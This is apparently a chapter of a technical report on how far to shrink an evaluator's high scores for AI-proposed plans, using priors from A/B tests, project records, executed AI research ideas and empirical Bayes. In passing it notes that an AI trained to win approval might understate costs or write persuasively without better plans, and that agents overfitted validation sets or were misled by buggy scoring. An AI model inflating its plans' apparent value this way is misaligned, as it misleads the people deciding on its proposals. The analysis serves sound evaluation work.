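Large internet companies have the best records of what ideas are worth. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to see either the current version of a page or a changed one. The difference between the groups estimates the true value of the change relative to leaving the page alone. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) collected published success rates in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, which they treat as rough because companies count successes differently.

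| Where people tested the ideas | Share that succeeded | Share of apparent winners that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% |

The last column assumes that a test detects 80% of real improvements and wrongly passes 2.5% of ideas that do nothing. At a success rate of 10%, testing 1,000 ideas would pass 80 real improvements and about 22 ideas that do nothing.

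Most successes are small. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relative gain from a change, called the lift, is typically under 1% and rarely above 2% or 3%. Its main case is a journal article which reported that rounding the corners of buttons raised clicks by 55%, based on a test with 919 visits. With so few visits, the error in the measured lift has an SD of about 33 percentage points. Given a prior mean of zero, the corrected lift is 0.05% if the prior SD is 1%, and 0.2% if it is 2%. Kohavi and colleagues then ran the test on three large websites with about 7 million users in total and found a combined lift of 0.21%, too small to distinguish from zero. A prior based on ordinary past tests had therefore brought the 55% estimate close to the result of the much larger tests.

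A success rate alone doesn't determine a prior, because it fixes only the relationship between the prior's mean m and SD τ. Airbnb's search team ran 250 experiments in a year and a half, and the average successful one raised bookings by 0.3%. A normal prior that matches this figure and the 8% success rate has a mean of −0.93% and an SD of 0.66%, which implies that the typical idea would noticeably reduce bookings. This is hard to reconcile with other evidence. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* (2021) examined 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform and estimated that about 70% of the effects were truly zero. The record supports a low prior mean, but the prior may not be normal.

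### The argument that a superhuman plan has no reference class

Buttons and roads have thousands of precedents. A plan better than any that a person could devise seems to have none, and this suggests an argument against shrinking its estimate at all:

1. A prior needs comparable past cases.
2. A superhuman plan resembles no past case.
3. Therefore no prior is available for a superhuman plan.

Premise 1 is too strong. Kahneman and Tversky distinguish data about a class from a Bayesian prior, which is what someone believes before getting a particular piece of information. They accept that some forecasts, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia, have almost no class data behind them, but people can still hold reasonable beliefs about these. An analyst does need comparable cases to check a prior against outcomes, but this implies only that nobody can check the prior for a superhuman plan in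 that way.

No one can act without a prior. Accepting an estimate of 600 at face value amounts to using the extremely wide prior described earlier, under which a true value of a million is about as likely as a true value of ten. For most plans, that is a much bolder assumption than any drawn from the record of human projects.

Premise 2 depends on which features the analyst compares. A plan based on a new scientific idea may still need permits, suppliers, money and trained staff, and people have long experience of how those go wrong. When developers wanted to estimate the cost of fusion power plants, which nobody has built, the specialists cited by Cantarelli and colleagues argued for a reference class of other projects with similar novelty and complexity.

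People also tend to exaggerate how unusual their projects are. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, 2025) reports a survey in which the managers of 219 projects rated from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. Some 28% gave a rating of 7 or more, yet few if any of the 1,300 or more projects studied for the paper were really unique. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) found that, among the same 219 projects, those that seemed more unique to their managers performed worse. These were all human projects, so the findings can't establish that an AI's plan has a precedent, but they are a reason to search hard for one before accepting that none exists.

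Calling a plan "superhuman" also assumes part of what the analyst is trying to find out. Before anyone carries out the plan, the analyst knows only that an AI proposed it and that an evaluator gave it a high score. Many worthless plans could fit that description.

The argument is partly right. Human projects can show how plans fail, but not how much the best possible plan would achieve, because no human project has achieved that much. The lack of precedents is therefore a serious problem for τ, and especially for the upper end of the prior, but less so for m.

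### Ordinary plans have too many classes

Ordinary plans have a reference class problem as well. The same event belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which class is used. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the main interpretations of probability all face versions of this problem, including the one that treats probability as a person's degree of belief, although philosophers usually treat it as a difficulty for those who define probability as a frequency. A Bayesian analyst therefore can't escape the problem by calling the prior subjective.

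A project can belong to several reference classes with different track records. For example, a new idea for Bing, Microsoft's search engine, belongs to three of the classes above: Bing ideas (15% succeed), Microsoft ideas (33%) and ideas at large internet companies (a median of 10%). Similarly, a computerised rail signalling system is both a rail project and an information technology project. In figures that Cantarelli and colleagues collect, the average cost overrun is 40% for rail and 73% for information technology.

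Narrow classes are small, so their averages are uncertain. The 18 Hong Kong estimates had an average overrun of 11% and an SD of 38%, which gives the average a standard error of 9 percentage points. A database of 863 road projects from 34 countries had an average overrun of 20% and an SD of 30%, with a standard error of 1 point. The Hong Kong class is more similar to the next Hong Kong road, but the gap between 11% and 20% could be due to chance.

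Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, argue that the reference class problem eases when someone makes many predictions at once but remains for a single case. A company that carries out hundreds of AI-generated plans can learn which classes predict well, but someone deciding about one unprecedented plan has to choose the class by judgement. The superhuman plan is an extreme case of this difficulty, which forecasters already face.

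### Wider classes and mixtures

The simplest response to a lack of close precedents is to use a broader class, such as all ambitious public programmes instead of all job-placement programmes. A broader class often has a wider spread, because it combines the variation within each type of plan with the differences between types. (This isn't guaranteed. The worldwide road overruns varied less than those in Hong Kong.)

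A wider spread increases the weight on the evaluator's estimate. In the earlier example, doubling τ from 100 to 200 raised the novel plan's corrected value from 120 to 300. An analyst who broadens the class because the plan is unfamiliar therefore ends up trusting the evaluator more, even though the plan is unfamiliar to the evaluator too.

A mixture keeps several classes in play. The analyst gives each class k a starting probability w_k, and after seeing the estimate updates it by Bayes' rule:

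new probability of class k ∝ w_k × N(V; m_k, τ_k² + σ²)

The last factor is the normal density of the estimate in that class. The corrected value is the average of the corrected values for each class, weighted by the new probabilities. Suppose a plan belongs either to an ordinary class with an SD of 100 or to an exceptional class with an SD of 400. Both classes have a mean of zero, and σ is 200.

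| Starting probability of the exceptional class | Corrected value, estimate of 250 | Corrected value, estimate of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 120 |
| 5% | 56 | 221 |
| 20% | 75 | 354 |
| 100% | 200 | 480 |

If the starting probability that a plan is exceptional is 20%, the estimate of 600 raises it to 65%, because such a high estimate is rare among ordinary plans. The estimate of 250 lowers it to 17%. A mixture therefore shrinks very high estimates by a smaller proportion than moderate ones. This is correct if exceptional plans exist and σ is right. If σ is too small, the analyst mistakes the evaluator's large errors for exceptional plans.

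The result is also sensitive to the starting probability. Raising it from 5% to 20% adds 133 to the corrected value of the high-scoring plan, and the analyst can't determine from the record of human projects which figure is right for an AI. Cantarelli and colleagues describe related methods that give more weight to the past cases most similar to the new one. Early results are promising, but few people have tested these methods.

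### Splitting a plan into steps

*The Uniqueness Trap* recommends another approach, which is to break a project that has no precedent into components that do. An AI's vaccination plan might involve steps such as buying a refrigerated fleet, training staff and winning the consent of local leaders. Suppose there are five steps, each with a success rate of 90% in the record, and the plan works only if all five succeed. The obvious estimate of the plan's chance of success is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

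This multiplication assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. The five success rates alone don't support that assumption, because they are compatible with any overall chance of success between 50% and 90%.

| How failures at the five steps relate | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|
| No two steps ever fail together | 50% |
| The steps are independent | 59% |
| A shared cause ruins every step in 8% of cases; otherwise they are independent | 82% |
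| All steps fail together or none does | 90% |

In the third row, the shared cause of failure might be a government that withdraws its support. Each step still succeeds 90% of the time, but the failures cluster together, so the whole plan succeeds more often than multiplying the step probabilities would suggest.

Multiplying failure rates as if failures were independent is too optimistic when a plan relies on backups. A plan might have three suppliers, each of which fails 20% of the time, and need only one to deliver. If their failures are independent, all three fail in 0.8% of cases. But if a port closure that stops all three accounts for 15 of the 20 percentage points, all three fail in about 15% of cases. An AI planner that adds backups and multiplies their failure rates could therefore report a plan as much safer than it is.

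Interactions between steps are harder to account for, because no step's record includes them. Each step's 90% success rate comes from projects that combined it with familiar steps. A new plan combines it with different ones, and these may clash. For example, the fleet that the AI chose may not suit the roads that the trained staff have to use. Five steps form ten pairs, and if each pair has an independent 5% chance of a clash that wrecks the plan, the plan's chance of success falls from 59% to 35%. Ten steps form 45 pairs, and the chance falls from 35% to 3%. The 5% is invented, because nobody has tried these combinations.

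These differences carry straight through to the prior mean. Suppose plans of similar scope are worth 300 when they work and lose 100 when they fail. The prior mean is then 136 if the five steps are independent, 230 with the shared cause and 41 with the clashes. (The 300 has to come from past plans. If it came from the evaluator's estimate of this plan, the analyst would be counting the estimate twice.)

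Kahneman and Tversky blame unrealistic plans partly on the habit of dividing a project into components, which draws attention to its details and away from how such projects usually end. The record of whole projects also includes delays and disputes that a list of steps leaves out because nobody thought of them. Splitting a plan is most useful for finding the one or two steps that have no precedent, but the whole plan still needs its own reference class, even a loose one.

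### Which way human records mislead

Human records probably make the average AI plan look better than it is. Park's sample contains only completed projects, and companies usually test an idea only after somebody has judged it worth building. An AI can generate thousands of plans that nobody has screened. Human planners also tend to know the organisation that will do the work, while a novel plan requires people to do things they have never practised. These are reasons to set m lower than the human record suggests, although results from AI proposals that people have carried out are better evidence.

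Other considerations favour the AI. The record of A/B tests comes largely from mature products, where earlier teams had found the big improvements, and a less explored field may have more of them left. Some human projects overrun because sponsors understate costs to win approval. An AI may have no such motive, though one trained to get its plans approved might. Most importantly, a system that can find better plans than people can will produce some outcomes beyond the range of the human record, which suggests a larger τ.

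If both adjustments are right, they move the corrected value of a high estimate in opposite directions, and the change in τ usually matters more. Take the estimate of 600 again, with σ at 200. The human record, with m at 0 and τ at 100, gives a corrected value of 120. Lowering m to −50 and raising τ to 200 gives 275. For any estimate below 83, the same changes lower the corrected value. A prior based on the human record would therefore undervalue the most promising AI plans and slightly overvalue the rest.

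That conclusion depends on keeping σ at 200, but the evaluator has had no practice scoring plans far outside the human record. If σ is 400, the corrected value is 80, lower than the 120 obtained from the human record. An analyst who raises τ because a plan is unlike anything on record should therefore reconsider σ for the same reason.

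## Priors from the record of AI proposals that were carried out

Even a plan unlike anything people have tried can belong to a class with a record, made up of earlier proposals that the same AI system generated, the same evaluator scored, and that were then carried out. These proposals can cover different subjects, so a vaccination plan and a battery design can belong to the same class. The record pairs each estimate with an outcome, which few records of human projects do. So far, most such records cover AI research, where carrying out a plan can take hours instead of years.

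### Fitting the correction to the record

The analyst plots the outcome of each past plan against its estimate and fits a straight line by least squares. The line passes through the two averages, so for a new plan with estimate V it gives

corrected value = average outcome + slope × (V − average estimate)

slope = r × (SD of outcomes / SD of estimates)

where r is the correlation between estimates and outcomes.

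In the normal model this slope is the weight α, because the estimates and outcomes have covariance τ² and the estimates have variance τ² + σ². If every estimate also contains a shared error b, the estimates average m + b and the outcomes average m. The line is then m + α(V − b − m), which is the usual formula with b subtracted from the estimate. The analyst can use the line without knowing m, b, τ or σ separately.

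Suppose 40 earlier plans had an average estimate of 300 with an SD of 200, an average outcome of 60 with an SD of 150, and a correlation of 0.4 between estimates and outcomes. The slope for predicting outcomes from estimates is then 0.3, and a new plan with an estimate of 600 has a corrected value of 60 + 0.3 × 300 = 150. If the normal model holds, the 95% interval is 0.07 to 0.53 for the slope and about 70 to 230 for the corrected value.

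Random noise in the outcomes scatters the points but doesn't change the fitted slope on average. Noise in the estimates flattens the slope, and the flatter slope is right for a new plan if its estimate is just as noisy. If four reviewers scored each past plan but only one has scored the new plan, the new estimate is noisier and the fitted slope is too high for it.

### Forty-three research ideas before and after

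The closest thing to a record of AI proposals that were carried out comes from *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, by Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025). They recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 24 written by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 by human experts. Each researcher named preferred topics, received a random idea from within them, and spent 103 hours on average turning it into experiments and a four-page paper. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the results, scoring them on scales from 1 to 10. Experts had scored the written ideas on the same scales in an earlier study.

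| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Correlation | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −0.02 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −0.32 | 4.40 | 4.48 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 |

The AI ideas' scores fell 1.98 points overall and 1.88 on effectiveness, while the human ideas' scores fell 0.63 and 0.05. The drop was significantly larger for the AI ideas on all four measures. They started ahead of the human ideas and ended behind, although the final gap is small enough that it could be due to chance.

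An appendix gives the correlations between the scores before and after the ideas were carried out, but not the slopes. If the scores were about equally spread out at both stages, the slopes are close to the correlations, which are about 0.17 for the effectiveness of AI ideas and about −0.09 for their overall score. A negative weight makes no sense in the normal model, so the overall figure amounts to a weight near zero. With 24 ideas, the 95% interval is about −0.25 to 0.54 for the effectiveness correlation and about −0.48 to 0.32 for the overall score correlation.

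The correction is large even though the slope is uncertain. An AI idea with an expected effectiveness of 8 would get a corrected score of 4.13 + 0.17 × 2.00, or about 4.5. On the reviewers' scale, 3 means mostly ineffective and 5 means mixed results. With a slope of 0.54, the top of the interval, the corrected score would be only 5.2.

The correlations are equally weak for the human ideas, so the problem isn't confined to AI writing. Experts seem to learn little about whether a research idea in this field will work by reading it. This matters for anyone who trains or tests an AI evaluator on expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs of AI safety proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for other humans. But even an evaluator that always agreed with the experts would have the same slope as they do,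 which is near zero for prompting research in the record above.

Novelty seems to be an especially poor guide to results. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of seven machine-learning competitions in which ratings of a method's novelty had a correlation of −0.06 with its measured effectiveness. Those ratings were not meant to forecast effectiveness, but an evaluator that gives extra points for novelty adds noise to an estimate of what will work.

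### Why the AI ideas fell further

The optimizer's curse in its plain form can't explain the fall, because ideas were assigned to the researchers at random, regardless of the reviewers' scores. When nobody selects on the estimates, the average fall measures the error they share. Someone who picked the highest-scoring of the 24 ideas would face the curse in addition to this shared error. With a slope of 0.17, that idea would lose 83% of its lead over the average AI idea.

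Selection at an earlier stage may still have inflated the scores. Zhang and colleagues point out that in the study that supplied the ideas, the AI system generated many candidates and kept only some, whereas each human expert contributed one idea. Suppose the AI's own ranking picked ideas whose ranking errors averaged 2 SDs above zero. If ranking errors have a correlation of ρ with the reviewers' errors, the reviewers' scores for those ideas will be too high by an average of 2ρ SDs of the reviewers' errors. At ρ = 0.5, that is one SD, even though the reviewers had no part in the selection. Carrying out a random sample of the AI's discarded candidates would show how much of the fall in scores this selection caused.

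The reviewers also applied different criteria after the experiments. Beforehand, some wrote that their score assumed the method would work. Afterwards, they could see whether it had, and they also criticised missing baselines, weak metrics and heavy computing requirements. Stricter criteria probably explain why even the human ideas' overall score fell by 0.63 points while their effectiveness score barely changed. Subtracting the human fall from the AI fall removes anything that affected both groups equally, and leaves 1.35 points overall and 1.83 on effectiveness. The adjustment is imperfect because closer scrutiny may lower the AI ideas' scores more.

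Poor execution is a less likely cause. Reviewers gave the code for both the AI and human ideas an average of 3.58 out of 5 and found both about equally faithful to the original idea. Researchers spent less time on the AI ideas (94 hours against 113) but knew the topics of those ideas slightly better. Six AI ideas proposed studies with human raters that proved too expensive, so the researchers used automatic scoring instead. When Si and colleagues excluded those six ideas, scores still fell significantly more for the AI ideas.

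Most of the extra drop in the AI ideas' scores therefore looks like an error shared across those ideas. Independent errors about single ideas would mostly cancel out over groups of 19 and 24, but the AI ideas started 1.17 points ahead on effectiveness and lost all of that lead.

An analyst needs to separate these causes only if the generator, the number of candidates or the kind of reviewer has changed since the record was compiled. Otherwise, the fitted line already includes them all. If the new system picks from ten thousand candidates and the old one picked from a hundred, for example, the upstream selection is stronger and a correction fitted to the old record will be too small.

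The study can't directly provide a weight for today's plans because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, the ideas covered only prompting methods in seven topics, and the outcomes are opinions about short papers. The more durable lesson is that a group of AI proposals can look better than human ones on every measure and then lose the whole advantage when carried out.

### Hundreds of ideas at a time

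Human researchers carry out proposals too slowly to build a large record, so Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, used a program instead. A language model proposes an idea, a model turns it into code, and a computing cluster runs the experiment and reports the result. One task was to improve the training of a small model that solves mathematics problems. The existing method reached 48.0% accuracy. Three AI models each proposed 500 changes. The figures below cover only ideas that changed the algorithm, not those that adjusted its settings.

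| Model that proposed the ideas | Average accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.5% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.5% | 61.6% |

The average AI-generated idea made the method worse by 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points, while the best ones improved it by 12 to 19 points. The same thing happened on the other task, training a small language model within a fixed time.

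Nobody estimated the value of these ideas beforehand, so we can't estimate a slope from the record, but we can roughly estimate m and τ. For Claude Opus 4.5, m is about −1.5 points. If the results were independent and normal, a best result 15 points above the average of some 480 ideas would imply a τ of about 5. An evaluator with an error SD of 10 points would then get a weight of 0.2, and a predicted gain of 20 points for a new idea would shrink to 2.8. The true distribution is surely messier, because later ideas built on earlier successes.

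Such a record also depends on who does the work. Ideas for this task from Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid result 84% of the time when the same model wrote the code, but only 42% when GPT-5 wrote it. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *IdeaScientist* that results reflect both the quality of an idea and the skill of whoever implements it. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), a study of economics papers, tried to separate the two. It found that AI-generated papers fell short of human ones by 2.23 SDs on the quality of their ideas and by 0.90 on execution. An analyst whose plan will be carried out more skillfully than those in the record should therefore expect better outcomes, but in economics, at least, weak ideas seem to be the larger problem.

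### When an agent picks its own best result

The best accuracies in the table are estimates. Each is the highest of several hundred scores on the data that guided the search, and each score in this task was the model's highest at any point in training. Si and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the best ideas work on other data or at a larger scale.

An AI agent that builds machine-learning systems tries many solutions, compares them on validation data and submits the one with the highest score. Researchers then score the submission on test data that the agent never saw. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on a long test from its results on 32 of the tasks. Over 34 attempts, the error on the six models used for validation fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model, which the agent couldn't see,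 rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The validation improvement therefore deserved no weight, although the test error is only a rough measure because it comes from a single model.

Larger validation sets give more reliable results. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, ran agents on 30 past data-science competitions and ranked them against the human entrants. When agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, their average rank stopped improving after a day and was at the 56th percentile after three days. When a separate program scored every solution on the same hidden data, the average rank after three days was the 76th percentile. Choosing the final solution by the scores that had guided the search worked nearly as well as choosing it by scores on fresh data. They conclude that lucky data splits and faulty scoring code, including bugs that produced perfect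 scores, had misled the agents, and that the agents hadn't memorised the validation data.

Even with the fixed scoring, the agents chose a solution about 4 percentile points below the best one they had found. This gap measures regret, not how much the estimate was too high, and it somewhat overstates the regret because the best of many test scores is also partly due to luck.

More candidates don't help much if their scores aren't comparable. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, found that the gap between the best available solution and the chosen one was 6.8 percentile points when an agent chose among independent attempts and 1.9 when it worked in one long session. They suggest that the single session reused one validation procedure, so its scores had more consistent errors. Running three sessions side by side raised the best available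 solution from the 69.3rd to the 71.8th percentile but the chosen one only from the 66.5th to the 67.8th, and the intervals overlapped widely.

Despite these cases, some validation scores are still informative. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that machine-learning benchmarks often stay informative after heavy reuse. The right weight for a score can be near zero if it is based on six cases and near one if it is based on a large, fixed set of hidden data. An analyst can measure this weight by holding back a separate test set, scoring all of an agent's candidates on both the validation and test sets, and fitting a line that predicts test gains from validation gains. One search can yield hundreds of pairs of gains in a few days. The slope covers only the step from validation to test, so a solution that does well on both may still fail in use.

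### How quickly a record goes out of date

The regression assumes that the next plan comes from the same source as the old ones, but AI systems change within months. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the rate of this change by giving eight open-ended research tasks to 20 AI models released between 2023 and 2026. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed AI coder ran them. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task was the standard for comparison.

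The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best experts with 2.3 times less computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. The quality of the final result, measured as a gain over a weak baseline, has doubled about every 15 months over the whole period. This slower rate is the relevant one for a prior on true value. At that rate, the gain would roughly triple in two years, which is about the time since Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote its 24 ideas.

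Evaluators seem to improve on a different schedule from generators. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation between runs makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. Models have closed half of the gap between the two, and if the trend continues, future models would close 90% of it by October 2030. A record's m and τ, which depend on the generator, may therefore go out of date at a different time from its σ, which depends on the evaluator.

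The tasks had quick and precise scoring, which most plans lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four tasks, each model's efficiency fell by about half. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None of these, and none of the human submissions, contained a component absent from the literature. So even this recent record includes no plan that is new in the strongest sense, and an analyst who applies it to such a plan is still extrapolating.

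The simplest way to keep a record current is to give recent cases more weight, for example by halving a case's weight for every h months of age. The cost is a smaller effective record. Cases with weights w carry as much information as

(Σw)² / Σw²

equally weighted cases. A record with one case a month for three years has 36 cases, but they count as only 17 with a half-life of six months and as 9 with a half-life of three.

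Another option is to let the average outcome drift over time but fit one slope to the whole record:

outcome = a + c × date + slope × V

If the trend is steady and the evaluator hasn't changed, old cases still help to estimate the slope, which is the harder quantity to pin down. In late 2025, a forecaster who relied on the 14-month doubling time would have expected research efficiency to grow 1.6-fold in nine months. A 3-month doubling time gives eightfold growth over the same period.

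A correction based on older systems can be too severe for newer ones, but it can also be too weak. A generator that writes more convincingly can raise its scores without improving its plans. If persuasive writing improves faster than planning, the shared error grows and the record understates it. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, compared 26 research ideas that people had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge who read only the text preferred the untested version in ten cases, and access to the literature didn't prevent this.

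Retraining can also change the spread of a system's ideas. In their 2026 experiments, Si and colleagues rewarded a model for ideas that scored well when run. This improved the average result but not the best one. Versions of two simple changes made up 51 of every 128 ideas for the language-model task at the start and 119 by the end. A prior fitted before the training would have had too low a mean and probably too large a τ. The number of model versions since the record began can therefore matter more than the record's age in months.

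### Plans that nobody carried out

A record contains only the plans that went ahead, and whether this biases the line depends on how people chose them. If they chose only by the estimates, the line remains correct on average, because among plans with an estimate of 600, for example, the ones that went ahead are no better or worse than the others. The slope will be less certain, though, because the record will contain few plans with low estimates.

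The line is misleading when people also use knowledge missing from the record to decide which plans to approve. Suppose the plans' true values have a mean of 0 and an SD of 100, and the evaluator's errors have an SD of 200. A manager makes a second, independent estimate that is just as inaccurate, and approves a plan only if the two estimates average more than 200.

| Estimate V | Average true value, all plans | Average true value, approved plans |
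|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 88 |
| 600 | 120 | 125 |

The manager approves a plan with a score of 200 only if he or she thinks highly of it, so the approved ones are better than most plans with that score. The slope between the two rows is 0.2 for all plans but 0.09 for the approved ones. An analyst who applied this record to an unscreened batch would value the plans with a score of 200 at more than twice their true worth, and would underrate the advantage of a high score. If the manager had written down the second judgement, the analyst could add it to the regression and remove the bias.

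Abandoned plans cause a similar problem. Of the 66 people who joined the 2025 study by Si and colleagues, 23 didn't finish, but only one stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out, so the dropouts probably didn't bias the results much. Automated records are more vulnerable. In the 2026 experiments, ideas produced after longer reasoning failed to run more often, so a record of only completed runs favours simple ideas. An analyst should record a failed plan at its actual value, counting its costs, instead of leaving it out.

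Published research is a poor substitute for a complete record. Liu and colleagues collected 2.77 million ideas from papers, but these are ideas that somebody pursued and wrote up, and the versions used to train and test the system leave out the measured results. Li and Chen point out that the published idea is also rarely the original one, because researchers revise their ideas as results come in. Pairing the final version with its outcome makes planning look more reliable than it was. The record should include the original text and the estimate it received at the time.

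The surest remedy is to carry out some plans at random. An organisation might approve every plan above a threshold and choose one in ten of the rest by lottery. Each plan chosen by lottery then gets a weight of ten in the regression, because it represents ten plans with similar scores. A lottery is acceptable for software experiments but not for plans that could do serious harm. The record will therefore contain almost no outcomes for plans that people rejected as dangerous, and a slope fitted to the other plans cannot reliably predict what those outcomes would have been.

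## Priors from the spread of the candidate plans

A new kind of plan may not have a record of outcomes yet. But if an AI proposes forty plans, the analyst has forty estimates, and their spread gives some information about the spread of the true values. In a method called empirical Bayes, statisticians derive a prior from a set of estimates and then use it to correct each one.

Walters (2024), in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*, sets out the procedure in three steps. The analyst gets an estimate and an error SD for each case, infers the distribution of true values from all the cases together, and uses that distribution as the prior for each one. In the normal model, the second step is a subtraction. The estimates have a variance of τ² + σ² if errors are independent of true values and of one another, so

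τ² = variance of the estimates − σ²

The prior mean m is the average of the plans' estimates. The prior variance is the variance of those estimates minus σ², or minus the average of σ² if σ differs between plans. The analyst doesn't need a reference class from outside the pool.

### One pool, two conclusions

Suppose forty candidate plans have estimates with a mean of 0 and a variance of 12,500 (an SD of about 112), and the best-scoring plan has an estimate of 250. These figures are invented, but forty draws from a normal distribution with that mean and variance would usually produce a top score of about this size.

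| Evaluator's error SD (σ) | Implied τ | Weight α | Corrected value of the top plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112 | 1.0 | 250 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.8 | 200 |
| 79 | 79 | 0.5 | 125 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.2 | 50 |
| 112 or more | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

An analyst who believes σ is 50 keeps most of the top estimate, while one who believes it is 100 discards most of it. They can't tell from the spread of the estimates which value is right.

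The method therefore reduces the problem to finding σ, which helps somewhat because the analyst can measure σ with tests on plans with known outcomes. But when the weight is low, small errors in σ change it a lot. Estimating σ at 90 instead of 100 raises the weight from 0.20 to 0.35, and estimating it at 110 lowers the weight to 0.03.

Forty estimates also determine their variance only roughly, with a 95% interval from about 8,400 to 20,600. The weight could then be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.88 if σ is 50, which is tolerable, but anywhere from 0 to 0.51 if σ is 100.

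### The James–Stein result

In 1961, the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein proved that this kind of shrinkage improves on the raw estimates even if the true values don't come from a normal distribution, or from any distribution at all. In the version that shrinks towards the average estimate, the weight is

1 − (N − 3)σ² / S

where N is the number of plans and S is the sum of the squared differences between each estimate and the average. Dividing σ² by the observed variance would shrink slightly too much on average, and using N − 3 instead of N − 1 corrects for this. In the example, S is 39 × 12,500 = 487,500, so the weight is 0.81 if σ is 50 and 0.24 if σ is 100.

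The theorem requires at least four plans, independent normal errors and a known σ that is the same for every plan. The corrected estimates then have a smaller expected total squared error than the raw ones, whatever the true values are.

The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* illustrates the gain from shrinkage with 18 baseball players, predicting each player's average for the rest of the 1970 season from his share of hits in his first 45 attempts. The total squared error of the shrunken predictions was 0.28 times that of the raw ones. The analyst knew σ almost exactly, because the chance variation in 45 attempts follows from simple probability, but there is no such calculation for a language model that scores a plan.

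Shrinkage doesn't require a large pool of candidates. In *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments*, Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon (2019) ran simulations based on 17 Facebook experiments, each comparing between 3 and 72 versions of a message. Shrinkage reduced the squared error by about 15% on average, and about ten versions were enough to get most of the gain. Estimates improved for most versions but got worse for some of the most extreme ones.

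That exception matters to someone who will carry out only one plan, because the theorem concerns the total error over the whole pool. Walters gives the expected squared error for a case with a particular true value, and it follows that shrinkage helps only if that value is within

√(2τ² + σ²)

of the prior mean. In the example, this distance is 150 if σ is 50 and 122 if σ is 100. Shrinkage does most harm to the estimate of a truly exceptional plan, which is the kind that the search is meant to find. The analyst can't avoid this by trusting every high score, because if σ is 100 most high scores belong to ordinary plans.

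One compromise is to limit how far shrinkage can move any estimate. The baseball player Roberto Clemente had a raw average of 0.400, which shrinkage lowered to 0.294, and he then hit 0.346. Limiting the change to one σ would have produced an estimate of 0.334 and reduced the overall gain from shrinkage by about 10%. For AI-generated plans, such a limit is safe only if σ is right. If the evaluator's true error SD is 200 and the analyst enters 50, shrinkage can lower an estimate by at most 50, even if the estimate is hundreds too high.

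### Tweedie's formula

The normal model gives every plan with the same σ the same weight. Tweedie's formula allows the correction to follow whatever shape the pool has. According to *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), the statistician Herbert Robbins first reported it in 1956. Let f(V) be the density of the estimates, which says how common estimates near V are. If g is the unknown prior, then

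f(V) = ∫ g(μ) φ(V − μ) dμ

where φ is the normal density of the error, with SD σ. Differentiating φ with respect to V multiplies it by (μ − V)/σ². Dividing the result by f(V) turns the integral into an average over the true values that could lie behind the estimate V:

f′(V) / f(V) = (posterior mean − V) / σ²

Rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

posterior mean = V + σ² × (slope of log f at V)

The prior g has dropped out, so the analyst only has to estimate f, and the pool provides a sample from it. Near the top of the pool, higher estimates are rarer, so the slope is negative and the correction lowers the estimate. If the estimates in the example are normal, the slope at 250 is −250/12,500 = −0.02. Multiplying this by a σ² of 2,500 lowers the estimate by 50, and multiplying it by 10,000 lowers the estimate by 200. These match the corrections in the table, and the choice between them still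 depends entirely on σ.

The formula requires independent normal errors, but it allows any distribution of true values. It also requires enough plans to estimate a slope, and there are few at the top of the pool. In a normal pool of forty, only one or two estimates would exceed 200. Analysts usually count the estimates in narrow bands and fit a smooth curve to the logarithm of the counts, as Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) describe in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*. With a small pool, the slope at the top depends mostly on the type of curve the analyst chose. Genetics suits the method better, because one study can provide estimates for a very large number of variants. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes its use there.

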